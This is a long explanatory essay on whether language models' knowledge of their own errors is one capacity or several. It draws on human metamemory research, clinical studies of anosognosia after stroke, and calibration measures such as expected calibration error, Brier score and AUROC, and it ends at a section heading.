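# Is a language model's knowledge of its own errors and limits one capacity or several?

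## What self-knowledge of errors is, and what would show it to be one capacity

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a passage word by word. Such models make mistakes, and people can question them about those mistakes. Psychologists call judging and regulating one's own thinking metacognition. In their July 2026 review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues date the interest in metacognition for language models to 2023 and find no agreed definition of it for these models. For a language model, the word can safely mean only how well the model's statements and decisions about its own work fit the facts, which is measurable behaviour. Whether the model experiences anything is a separate matter. Much of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and circulates as preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

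Suppose a model calculates a company's tax bill in ten steps and makes a mistake at step six. We can ask how confident it is in the final figure, whether it can do this kind of calculation at all, whether it will stand by the figure or pass the job to an accountant, and which step contains the mistake. If a person answered all four questions well, most of us would think they knew their own work, but it is less obvious that a model's four answers depend on the same capacity. It may give its confidence as 95 per cent because it nearly always does, and rate tax calculations as hard because its training text describes them that way. It may withdraw the figure because the user sounded doubtful, and find the mistake in step six because it is good at arithmetic and would have found it in anyone's work.

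*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for building tests, sorts these abilities under three headings. Metacognitive knowledge includes knowing one's limitations, monitoring includes estimating whether an answer is right and noticing errors, and control includes correcting them. The framework describes what a system can do, not how it does it, so the three headings aren't evidence of three mechanisms. Burnell and colleagues also say that metacognitive knowledge could be considered a special case of world knowledge. If so, a model might answer questions about its abilities without using any information that only it has access to.

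### Monitoring and control

The distinction between monitoring and control comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental processes into two levels. The object-level does the task, such as recalling the capital of Finland, and the meta-level holds a model of what the object-level is doing. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an action.

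Control by itself returns no information, so a system needs a separate monitoring component. Monitoring can also exist without control, as in the "spylike" mechanism Nelson and Narens sketch, which receives information about a system but has no power over it. A language model might likewise detect that its tax figure is shaky and still give it, in which case we could infer little about its monitoring from its failure to withdraw the figure. Similarly, Nelson and Narens note that marijuana makes people more willing to give wrong answers in a recall test but doesn't affect how likely they are to recall the right one.

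In a language model, the same network typically produces an answer and later judges it, so the two levels are best read as two jobs. Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes, and studied introspective reports to find out where they are accurate and where they are distorted. The same approach suits language models, whose statements about themselves are one more kind of output to check.

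Monitoring judgements also differ in when they occur. Retrospective judgements follow an attempt, as when someone rates their confidence in an answer they have just given. Prospective judgements concern future performance, and Nelson and Narens distinguished three kinds: how easy something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one would recognise an answer that one cannot currently recall (the "feeling of knowing"). These three did not correlate highly with one another, which Nelson and Narens took as a sign that whatever underlies them probably has more than one dimension.

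Their own chapter also supports a more modest reading, in which one monitor has different information at different times. Someone who judges an item before studying it can go only by how hard it looks. After study they can also go by how well the studying went. The later judgements did predict recall better, as a single monitor with more information would (gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1, was 0.31 for judgements after study and 0.12 for those before). Similarly, a language model has only the question before an attempt, and afterwards it also has its answer and perhaps pages of working.

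### Two meanings of "several"

The claim that self-knowledge is several capacities may mean that different kinds of judgement are separate, so that a model could, in every subject, be good at stating its confidence but bad at locating its mistakes. Or it may mean that subject areas are separate, so that a model could know its limits in law but misjudge them in chemistry, whichever kind of judgement it was asked to make. Psychologists call an ability domain-general if it is equally available across areas and domain-specific if it is not, and they often use these terms for both distinctions.

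Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B either to rate their confidence in a single answer numerically or to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Some of the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training material, such as medicine and law, but training on one task did not reliably improve performance on the other. Taken at face value, this means the models' self-knowledge generalises somewhat across subjects but rather little across kinds of judgement. However, this is one experiment on two closely related tasks, and Liu and colleagues knew of no work that had considered whether a single global mechanism governs the metacognitive behaviour of language models.

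### Three hypotheses

The one-capacity hypothesis is that a model has an internal estimate of whether it is right and uses it to answer every question about its own work. The several-capacities hypothesis is that stating confidence, judging one's abilities, deciding whether to stand by an answer and finding a mistake don't all rely on the same routine, and that each may have its own. The no-self-knowledge hypothesis is that the model has only a rough idea of which questions are hard for anybody and a response style, which is a general tendency to answer one way, such as always claiming to be sure.

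| Evidence | One capacity | Several capacities | No self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations across models | Strong between all tests, after allowing for noise and general competence | Weak between some tests even after that allowance | Positive, but close to zero after allowing for question difficulty and response style |
| Double dissociations | None that recur on new questions | Some that recur on new questions and in new formats | Apparent ones that change with the answer format |
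| Internal signals | One signal predicts success on every task, and altering it shifts every judgement | Altering one signal leaves other judgements alone | The signal predicts other models' errors as well as the model's own |
| Training one skill | The other skills improve | The other skills stay as they were | Gains appear wherever the new answering habit or a better estimate of difficulty happens to help |

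Much of what passes for self-knowledge in people comes close to the no-self-knowledge hypothesis. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, had undergraduates predict how they would do on general-information questions that they had failed to answer. According to Nelson and Narens, the students' own predictions had a gamma of 0.28 with their later performance, and the average of what their peers predicted for themselves had a gamma of 0.12. Question difficulty, measured by the share of people who could recall each answer, was the best predictor, with a gamma of 0.38.

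People still seem to know something about their own memory that others don't. In two experiments that Nelson and Narens describe, a "target" ranked missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answer. An observer who had watched the target's attempts and a judge who had seen nothing each ranked the same questions for the target. The target's predictions were significantly more accurate than the judge's, and the observer's fell in between. *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993) later reported similar research with 106 target subjects.

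To show self-knowledge, a model's predictions about itself should be better than an outsider's, not just better than chance. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice exam questions. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In another comparison, the two were about equally good at predicting the correctness of either model. A private signal of correctness should have given each model an advantage in judging its own answers, but neither result shows this advantage.

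*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) gives similar evidence for models that handle images. Open models that had seen a graded record of 15 past answers in each area still misjudged their own accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. A simple formula that adjusted the accuracy in that record towards the average of other models was off by 5.8 points.

However, the hypothesis assumes that models have a shared sense of difficulty, and one experiment casts doubt on that. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam on a scale of 1 to 10 without solving them. They identified the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their own success. The hypothesis could still hold if models have a usable estimate of difficulty that they state badly, but it would then be harder to test.

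A model's response style can vary with the answers it is judging. The model in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) leaned heavily towards "yes" when asked whether its own answers were correct. But when researchers showed it wrong answers that it had not produced, on 1,929 questions, it readily rejected the ones that were plainly wrong. So its tendency to say "yes" reflected how hard the answers were to evaluate. This counts against the crudest version of the response-style hypothesis, that the model says "yes" to everything. It does not show self-knowledge, because a model that judges any answer on its merits would behave the same way.

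If a model states its confidence well but cannot locate its mistakes, the most likely explanation is that locating mistakes is harder. A double dissociation, in which a second model locates mistakes well but states its confidence badly, is stronger evidence for separate capacities because no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty can explain both results. Researchers have long used this argument in studies of patients with brain damage, including those with anosognosia, who are unaware of their own deficits. With language models, researchers must also rule out answering habits. A model that endorses every answer will seem to judge its answers well on a test where most are right and badly on a test where most are wrong.

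A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. A probe that works on two tasks may have found a signal of correctness common to both, or only a signal of difficulty. To help tell these apart, the researcher can alter the activity and see whether the model's judgements on both tasks change, and can check whether the signal predicts this model's errors better than it predicts another model's.

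Both transfer of training and its absence can mislead about whether a model has one capacity or several. Steyvers and colleagues expected practice at comparing questions to leave the accuracy of a model's confidence figures unchanged, because the practice involved no figures. They were more surprised that the figures separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Conversely, a model that has only learned to sound less certain may improve on several tests at once.

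### Why a correlation settles so little

The obvious way to tell whether there is one capacity or several is to give many models two tests and see whether the scores rise and fall together. However, a weak correlation is often evidence of poor tests rather than separate abilities.

Every score mixes a real difference between models with noise: which questions happened to come up, how someone worded the prompt, the randomness in the model's output. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, and researchers estimate it by repeating the test or by comparing one half with the other. Noise in one test normally has nothing to do with noise in the other, so it adds nothing to how far the two sets of scores move together. It does widen the scatter of each set, and a correlation divides the shared movement by the scatter. Hence the formula for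 attenuation, the shrinking of correlations by noise:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

A weak correlation between two tests may only reflect their unreliability, so interpreting it requires knowing their reliabilities. If two tests measure exactly the same ability, as the one-capacity hypothesis implies, their true correlation is 1. But if their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation should be at most about 0.55, the square root of 0.6 × 0.5. For tests with these reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.55, and an observed 0.45 to about 0.82.

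The same noise can also create false dissociations. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.55, the tests will rank nearly one pair of models in three in opposite orders. A large table of results will therefore contain many cases where one model beats another on one test and loses to it on a second, even when both tests measure a single ability. Small samples also make the correlation itself uncertain. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.55 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.80.

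The choice of questions also affects how accurate a person's self-monitoring appears. When Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues compared adjacent questions in a person's own ranking, the feeling of knowing had a gamma of zero. When they compared questions from the top and bottom of the ranking, gamma reached 0.77. Nelson and Narens concluded that a low value reflects the task and the spread of the items as well as the person's ability to monitor. A test made up of questions of nearly equal difficulty could produce a low gamma even for someone who monitors their own knowledge well.

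A test can be highly reliable without measuring self-knowledge. In their earliest experiments, Nelson and Narens found people who were very consistent about which items they felt they would recognise, but whose feelings barely predicted which items they did recognise. They compared this to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same false image every time. A language model's habit of claiming certainty is just as repeatable, so two tests that both pick up the habit will correlate well for that reason alone.

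General competence can produce a strong correlation too. A model that is good at tax calculations will find more errors in them, whether its own or someone else's, and it may also follow the instructions of a confidence test more exactly. Liu and colleagues make a related complaint, that general ability can influence results on existing benchmarks of metacognition. If general competence correlates at 0.7 with each of two tests that have nothing else in common, the tests will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is barely distinguishable from the 0.55 that two noisy tests of the same ability would give. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to compare models that do equally well on the task itself or control for competence statistically, though a noisy measure of competence will remove too little of its effect.

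## What clinical work on unawareness found

Some people with brain damage do not know what is wrong with them, and neurologists have long argued about whether they have lost one faculty or several. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025) recounts how the French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two such patients in 1914. Both had lost the use of their left limbs after a stroke in the right half of the brain, and both were unaware of the paralysis, or seemed to be. Babinski named the condition anosognosia, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease". In severe cases, a patient asked to clap may claim to have clapped when they have not.

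Some of Babinski's patients had feared paralysis for years but showed no concern once they were paralyzed, according to *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* (Gainotti, 2026). He therefore suspected that denial might sometimes protect the patient, which gave him a reason to say only that patients "seemed" unaware. A false statement about oneself can come from missing knowledge or from unwillingness to admit something, and we can't tell which from the statement alone.

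Doctors now also use the term for unawareness of many other deficits, including blindness, memory loss and language disorders. Even among patients with paralysis, estimates of how common it is range from less than 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent (Gainotti, 2023, *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*). Studies use different criteria, and the results also depend on when researchers assess patients, because many recover their awareness within three months of the stroke.

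### Unaware of one deficit, aware of another

A stroke in the right hemisphere often causes neglect as well as paralysis. Patients with neglect fail to attend to the left side of space, so they may leave out the left half of a drawing even though their eyes work. If awareness of deficits were a single capacity that a patient either has or lacks, a patient with both paralysis and neglect should recognise both or neither.

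Jehkonen, Ahonen and colleagues (2000), in *Unawareness of deficits after right hemisphere stroke*, tested this on 57 consecutive patients, interviewing and examining them ten days, three months and one year after the stroke. Twelve patients were aware of either their weakness or their neglect, but not both. According to Gainotti's 2023 review, ten of them knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two the reverse. Jehkonen and colleagues concluded that awareness of each deficit can be impaired independently. They added that general cognitive disorder may also reduce awareness, because the unaware patients had poorer verbal memory and were more confused about where they were or what day it was.

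The imbalance between ten and two is not surprising. An examiner can see at once that an arm doesn't move but needs special tests to document neglect, as Gainotti points out, and the patient is probably in a similar position. Several other studies found the same imbalance. Bisiach, Vallar and colleagues (1986), in *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere*, investigated unawareness of paralysis and of visual loss in 97 patients. Berti and colleagues (1996) examined 34 patients with complete paralysis of one side. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, assessed 64 stroke patients, and Ronchi, Bolognini and colleagues (2014), in *(Un)awareness of unilateral spatial neglect*, tested 29 patients, 17 of whom had neglect. Gainotti's review gives these counts, some of which cover only part of a study's patients:

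| Study | Unaware of paralysis or weakness | Unaware of neglect or visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach and colleagues | 12 of 36 (33%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Berti and colleagues | 9 of 34 (26%) | 6 of 10 for reading, 8 of 17 for drawing |
| Marcel and colleagues | 12 of 42 (29%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Ronchi and colleagues | None | 17 of 17 (100%) |

The work of Bisiach and colleagues is a classic source on dissociation. They found patients who were unaware of their paralysis without having neglect, and patients with neglect who knew that they were paralysed. Unawareness of visual loss and neglect also each occurred without the other. This counts against the simplest explanation of anosognosia, that patients overlook a paralysed left arm because they overlook everything on the left. Some patients also go on denying the weakness even when someone shows them the paralysed arm on their good side.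 However, the separation of unawareness from neglect does not show that awareness of movement is separate from awareness of vision.

Ronchi and colleagues looked for differences within neglect itself. They had patients judge their own performance before and after each of several tasks, and compared them with 27 people without brain damage. The patients judged themselves accurately on a language task and fairly well on reading and on complex tasks that combined vision and movement. But they overestimated how well they could mark the middle of a line or draw from memory. Ronchi and colleagues inferred that separate processes monitor different kinds of performance.

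A simpler interpretation is that errors are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. Someone who misses the left half of a sentence reads nonsense, but someone who doesn't attend to the left end of a line can mark it well to the right of the middle and still see the mark as central. If so, a single monitor would detect reading errors well and line errors badly, because reading gives it better evidence. The study had no patients with the opposite pattern, so its results can't rule this out.

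Unawareness can be even more specific. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) cites patients who were unaware of paralysis in an arm but aware of it in a leg, or the reverse, and others who knew they had lost feeling on one side but not that they had lost movement.

### Aware when asked in another way

Marcel and colleagues asked patients with paralysis how well they could do two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot. They then asked how well the examiner could do each task in the patient's current condition. Some patients who overestimated their own ability did not overestimate the examiner's. Both questions have the same correct answer, so these patients had information about their deficit that they did not use when judging themselves.

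*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* later studied this effect in two experiments with right-hemisphere stroke patients, and the rest of its title describes third-person awareness of the deficit as preserved. It also cites earlier work in which patients with anosognosia were worse than other neurological patients at taking a third person's perspective. If both results hold, the patients' better answers in the third person do not come from being generally good at taking other people's perspectives.

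Video can have a similar effect. Watching a recording of their own failed movements has helped some patients recognise their paralysis, and Gainotti's 2026 editorial suggests that the recording bypasses a faulty first-person monitor. It also describes a patient whose awareness improved with this treatment, but who was so distressed by the discovery that he tried to avoid further sessions. His distress suggests that motivated denial could also explain part of the third-person effect, since patients may find it less painful to say that the examiner couldn't tie the knot than to admit that they couldn't.

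Patients' behaviour can also differ from what they say. Bottini and colleagues note that patients who deny being paralysed usually don't object to staying in bed. Marcel and colleagues heard patients explain how they would manage a two-handed task, and some of the explanations, such as one patient's proposal to use a robot, were so bizarre that they implied some awareness of the problem.

Timing is another source of differences. Some of the patients in this study did not notice that a movement had failed. Others noticed and soon forgot, and seemed unable to update what they believed about their bodies. Marcel and colleagues found a double dissociation here as well: patients could miss the failures as they happened yet know about the paralysis, or the other way round. Rehabilitation specialists make a related distinction between patients who don't understand that they have a disability, those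 who recognise it only when it causes a problem, and those who can foresee the problem. (Clinical insight scales often add up the answers to questions of several kinds, which can hide such differences.)

Bottini and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms. Patients who claim to have clapped may no longer be continuously comparing the movement they intended with the movement they made. Patients who admit they can't clap after trying may have relied, until then, on old knowledge that arms can move and on memories of moving them. In one case, researchers passed a weak electric current through a patient's scalp over the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement. His awareness improved, but only when he attempted the action with his eyes open. His judgements of actions he hadn't attempted did not change.

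### What a double dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists highly value the two rare patients in the study by Jehkonen and colleagues, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a single quantity, *r*, determines how well a patient monitors anything. The patient notices paralysis if *r* is at least some threshold *p*, and neglect if *r* is at least some threshold *n*.

A patient who notices paralysis but misses neglect must have *p* ≤ *r* < *n*. The one-quantity theory easily explains this single dissociation, because *n* is higher than *p* if neglect is harder to notice. A patient who notices neglect but misses paralysis must have *n* ≤ *r* < *p*, which requires *p* to be higher than *n*. Since *p* can't be both lower and higher than *n*, no single quantity with fixed thresholds can account for both patients. The ten patients who missed only their neglect would therefore have been little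 evidence against the theory without the two who missed only their paralysis.

The argument depends on the thresholds being the same for everybody, which is doubtful. Deficits vary in severity, and one patient may have a paralysed arm and mild neglect while another has severe neglect and slight weakness. A single monitor that detects only the most obvious deficit would detect the paralysis in the first patient and the neglect in the second. To rule this out, researchers need patients whose two deficits are about equally severe, or they need to measure severity and adjust for it. Bisiach and colleagues found anosognosia to be doubly dissociated from more elementary neurological disorders, and Marcel and colleagues could find no single factor or combination of factors that accounted for all their patients. These findings help, but neither shows that the crucial patients had equally severe deficits.

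The argument also depends on the interviews measuring awareness without error. Suppose that all 57 patients had both deficits and that each was in fact aware of both or of neither. If each interview misjudged one patient in ten, independently, about five patients would appear unaware only of their weakness and another five only of their neglect (57 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 5). An error rate of about 4 per cent could produce the two cases of apparent unawareness of weakness alone. But if errors were equally likely in both directions, twelve cases would split as unevenly as ten to two only about 4 per cent of the time. So the greater unawareness of neglect is probably real, but this study alone gives much weaker evidence for the reverse pattern, on which the double dissociation depends.

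Researchers usually deal with measurement error by retesting the same patients, but that wasn't possible here because unawareness of weakness had disappeared by the three-month follow-up. The best available evidence against measurement error is that other researchers have reported double dissociations in other patients, with different tests. Marcel and colleagues in particular compared patients' estimates with their performance on a range of tasks, rather than relying on one interview. Even so, awareness fluctuates in many patients, so an error rate of several per cent for a single interview doesn't seem high.

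Selection bias is a fair objection to single-case reports, because neuropsychologists publish striking cases, and anyone who searches enough hospital wards will find people at the extremes of any two noisy measures. The objection is weaker against Jehkonen and colleagues, who studied consecutive patients. But some selection remains even in group studies. Interviews require language, which left-hemisphere damage often impairs, and Gainotti's editorial cites work suggesting that studies have underestimated how many patients with such damage have anosognosia.

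I think the cumulative case against a single, all-or-none awareness is good, even though no one study settles it.

 Taken together, the studies make it likely that at least two things vary between patients. They don't tell us what those things are.

### Rival explanations

In *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (1989), McGlynn and Schacter developed an account in which a single awareness system receives information from many functions. If brain damage disconnected this system from the control of movement, a paralysed patient would be unaware of the paralysis but could still be aware of a memory problem. Damage to the system itself should leave the patient unaware of every deficit. In *Toward a Cognitive Neuropsychology of Awareness* (1990), Schacter calls explanations that involve damage to such a system, or its disconnection, first-order accounts. Second-order accounts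 don't involve such a system.

Like its rivals, this theory predicts double dissociations, because a stroke could cut either connection and spare the other. A double dissociation is therefore evidence against a single level of awareness, but not against a single system with several inputs.

The main alternative is that each function has its own monitor, and some lesion studies support it. Bottini and colleagues cite work from 2005 that linked unawareness of paralysis to damage in areas that monitor movement, including the premotor cortex, rather than in a general system that serves all the senses. Other researchers linked unawareness of lost sensation to a different structure, the putamen. But another 2005 study identified the posterior insula as the important area for unawareness of paralysis, and later studies found that widely distributed networks were involved. The anatomy fits separate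 monitors better than it fits one awareness centre, though the evidence has become less consistent as it has grown.

Agnew and Morris proposed a third explanation in 1998, the Cognitive Awareness Model, which researchers have applied mainly to Alzheimer's disease. In the model, as described in *Response: Commentary: Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* (Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi, 2020), a "personal data base" stores what people believe about their own abilities. Comparators check current performance against these beliefs and pass the result to a metacognitive awareness system, which makes the person aware of how well they are doing.

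Awareness can therefore fail at several points. A comparator may not detect a mismatch between what the person expected and what happened, a failure that Bertrand and colleagues call executive anosognosia. Poor autobiographical memory may also contribute, and a store that no longer accepts new information would explain why some of Marcel and colleagues' patients noticed their failures and then forgot them. Apathy may make errors easier to disregard by removing the emotional reaction to them. Like the single-system theory, the model has a common final stage, but its earlier stages can fail separately.

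Because this model has so many points of failure, it can fit almost any pattern of awareness after the fact. It therefore needs independent evidence about which stage has failed in a given patient. The same is true of a more recent proposal that Bottini and colleagues mention, in which the brain constantly predicts its own states and corrects the predictions, and anosognosia occurs when the correction goes wrong. This proposal offers a single explanation for all the dissociations without separate modules.

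Neurologists haven't agreed on which theory of unawareness is right. In an August 2026 editorial, *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, Pia, Amador and colleagues write that the variety of clinical cases suggests that no single mechanism can fully explain impaired awareness, but they think common mechanisms may underlie it across disorders. The clinical evidence is compatible with both claims, and it favours the view that awareness depends on partly separate mechanisms rather than on one indivisible faculty or on mechanisms with nothing in common.

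### Healthy people

Researchers can't look for lost abilities in people without brain damage, so they ask whether those who are good at judging their memory are also good at judging their eyesight. In *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, Rouault and colleagues (2018) combined earlier studies and found that metacognitive ability correlated across the senses but not between perception and memory. They warned that the studies may have been too small to detect such a correlation. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) did report correlations in metacognitive sensitivity across tasks.

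Brain research gives a similarly mixed picture. In *The neurological implications of metacognition*, Hulbig (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 47 imaging studies in which judgements about one's own thinking consistently activated parts of the prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the side of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses made people judge their performance less accurately but did not impair the performance itself, which suggests that monitoring is at least partly separate from doing the task. However, different parts of the prefrontal cortex contribute to different aspects of metacognition, and two tasks can activate the same region without relying on the same process. The article is a narrative review, and Hulbig does not claim to cover all the evidence.

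The behavioural studies mostly vary the subject matter and keep the judgement the same, with people rating their confidence after doing a task. A general ability to rate confidence would not show that people who have it are also good at foreseeing failure or finding their mistakes. Nelson and Narens reported weak correlations between three kinds of prediction about memory, which gives some reason to doubt that these abilities go together.

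### What carries over to language models

Anosognosia is a failure to notice a loss. A stroke patient who claims to be able to clap believes something that was true the week before, so it makes sense to ask why the patient hasn't updated that belief. A language model typically has no earlier healthy state, so its claims about itself can't be left over from one. If it overestimates its ability to do tax calculations, it may have learned that estimate from text about other systems or people, or it may have acquired a confident manner in training. Neither explanation requires a broken monitor, so anosognosia is at best a loose analogy for the model's error.

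Researchers can create something like a loss of ability by degrading a working model, then compare the model before and after. For instance, they can quantize it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. But quantization usually affects much of the network, whereas a stroke can destroy one region and spare its neighbours.

Double dissociations between models are also harder to interpret than those between patients. Neurologists can assume that two patients' brains were organised in broadly the same way before their strokes, so opposite deficits are informative about the parts of an ordinary brain. Two language models may differ in training text, size and how their developers taught them to answer. If one is better at stating confidence and the other at locating mistakes, the difference may only reflect what each was trained to do. A closer parallel to the clinical argument would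 be to alter one part of a single model's internal activity so that only its ability to state confidence suffers, and another part so that only its ability to locate mistakes suffers.

Models have some large advantages as experimental subjects. They don't recover between tests, tire or become upset by the results. Researchers can put the same saved model through thousands of questions and repeat the experiment, so they have much less excuse for basing a dissociation on two cases. They can also match the severity of the errors by checking whether the model can recognise equally obvious mistakes in two areas.

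Marcel and colleagues' change of wording is easy to copy with a language model. A researcher can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, then ask the same question about an identical answer attributed to another model. If the estimates differ, the model's judgement depends on whom the answer is attributed to. That wouldn't show that the model has hidden knowledge of its own failings, because it might judge any answer attributed to someone else more harshly. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to check whether the second set of estimates separates right answers from wrong ones better or is just lower overall.

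The clinical distinction between noticing a failure and learning from it also applies to language models. A model's parameters don't change in ordinary use, so it can recognise a mistake in one conversation and make the same overconfident claim in the next, much like the patients who noticed that they couldn't move and then forgot. The patients forgot because of brain damage, but this is how a model normally works unless someone gives it a record of its past mistakes. A model can therefore monitor its current answer well and still describe its general abilities poorly.

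## Stating how sure it is of an answer

The simplest question to ask a model about its own work is how likely its answer is to be right. Research on this goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). In a typical test, a researcher asks the model hundreds or thousands of questions, gets a confidence figure for each answer, grades the answers, and compares the figures with the grades.

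Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, for example as a whole number from 0 to 100, which is called verbalised confidence. They can also calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "C", the probability it gave to "C" can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, researchers can average the tokens' probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues' method, P(True), combines the two approaches. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

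The confidence a model states can differ a lot from its token probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 questions in older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1-70B. All the models stated a confidence above 80 per cent whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but more spread out, and were significantly more likely to exceed 80 per cent for right answers than for wrong ones. So the token probabilities contained information about correctness that was mostly missing from the stated figures.

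Whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities count as self-knowledge depends partly on the definition. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication*, argue that the true test is what the model itself states, because token probabilities require an outside observer to infer how sure the model is. That seems right for judging whether users can rely on what the model tells them, but token probabilities also matter for judging whether the model has an internal estimate that several tasks could share.

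### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70 per cent confidence every time. Model B states 95 per cent whenever it is right and 80 per cent whenever it is wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bands by confidence, often ten of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

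calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Model A's answers all fall in one band, where confidence and accuracy are both 70 per cent, so its calibration error is 0. Model B gives 70 answers at 95 per cent confidence, all right, and 30 at 80 per cent, all wrong. Its calibration error is a poor 0.275 (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80).

Yet model B's figures are far more useful, because anyone who noticed the pattern could discard every answer marked 80 per cent and have no errors left. Type-2 AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ("Type 2" refers to judgements about one's answers, and "type 1" to the task itself.) It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A ties on every pair and so scores 0.5, the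 same as chance, while model B scores 1, the maximum.

The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.210, and model B scores 0.194. By Brier score alone, these very different models would seem about equally good at judging their answers.

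Calibration and sensitivity are therefore separate properties even within a single test, though they may not come from separate capacities. Model B may have an excellent internal estimate of whether it is right but report that estimate as numbers between 80 and 95. If so, its poor calibration is a matter of response style, and relabelling its two figures as 0 and 100 would fix it. Relabelling could not make model A sensitive, because it gives the same figure for every answer. Sensitivity is thus better evidence than calibration of whether a model has any estimate at all.

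But good sensitivity doesn't establish self-knowledge either. A hypothetical model C also gets 70 out of 100 questions right. Half of the questions are easy, and it gets 90 per cent of those right. The other half are hard, and it gets 50 per cent right. It states 90 per cent confidence for every easy question and 50 per cent for every hard one, without using any information about its own attempts.

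| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Model B: 95% if right, 80% if wrong | 0.275 | 0.194 | 1.00 |
| Model C: 90% if easy, 50% if hard | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |

Model C has perfect calibration, the best Brier score and a respectable AUROC, but its confidence reflects only how hard each question is, which an outsider could also judge. An AUROC in the 0.70s is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless researchers have also checked how well question difficulty predicts whether the same answers are correct.

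### How well calibrated models are

Language models are usually overconfident, but they can be underconfident on easy questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models averaged 88 per cent confidence and got 79 per cent of questions right. They were overconfident on logical puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6 per cent. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

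People show the same hard-easy effect. In the explanation that Michael and colleagues consider simplest, confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows with difficulty and easy questions produce underconfidence. A noisy estimate is enough to cause this, without any special tendency to overrate oneself.

To measure the effect more precisely, Michael and colleagues told models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They used official life tables to find the real probability. On the 1-year questions, the models gave an average probability of 34.2 per cent, but their guesses had only a 9.6 per cent chance of being within a year of the truth.

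The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as questions became harder. Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A model that gave the same confidence throughout would have a slope of about 1, and a model whose confidence fell in line with difficulty would have a slope of about 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. Accuracy can't explain the gap between them, because Haiku's guesses had a 53 per cent chance of being close enough and DeepSeek-R1's had a 54 per cent chance. The average slope was 0.168 for five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.732 for six ordinary chat models.

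This is good evidence that a pure response style describes only some models, but weaker evidence that the better models know anything about themselves. A model can tell how hard a life-expectancy question is from its wording, since a 20-year window is easier to hit than a 1-year window. It can then estimate the odds from what it knows about mortality, and would do equally well at judging someone else's guess.

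### Allowing for skill at the task

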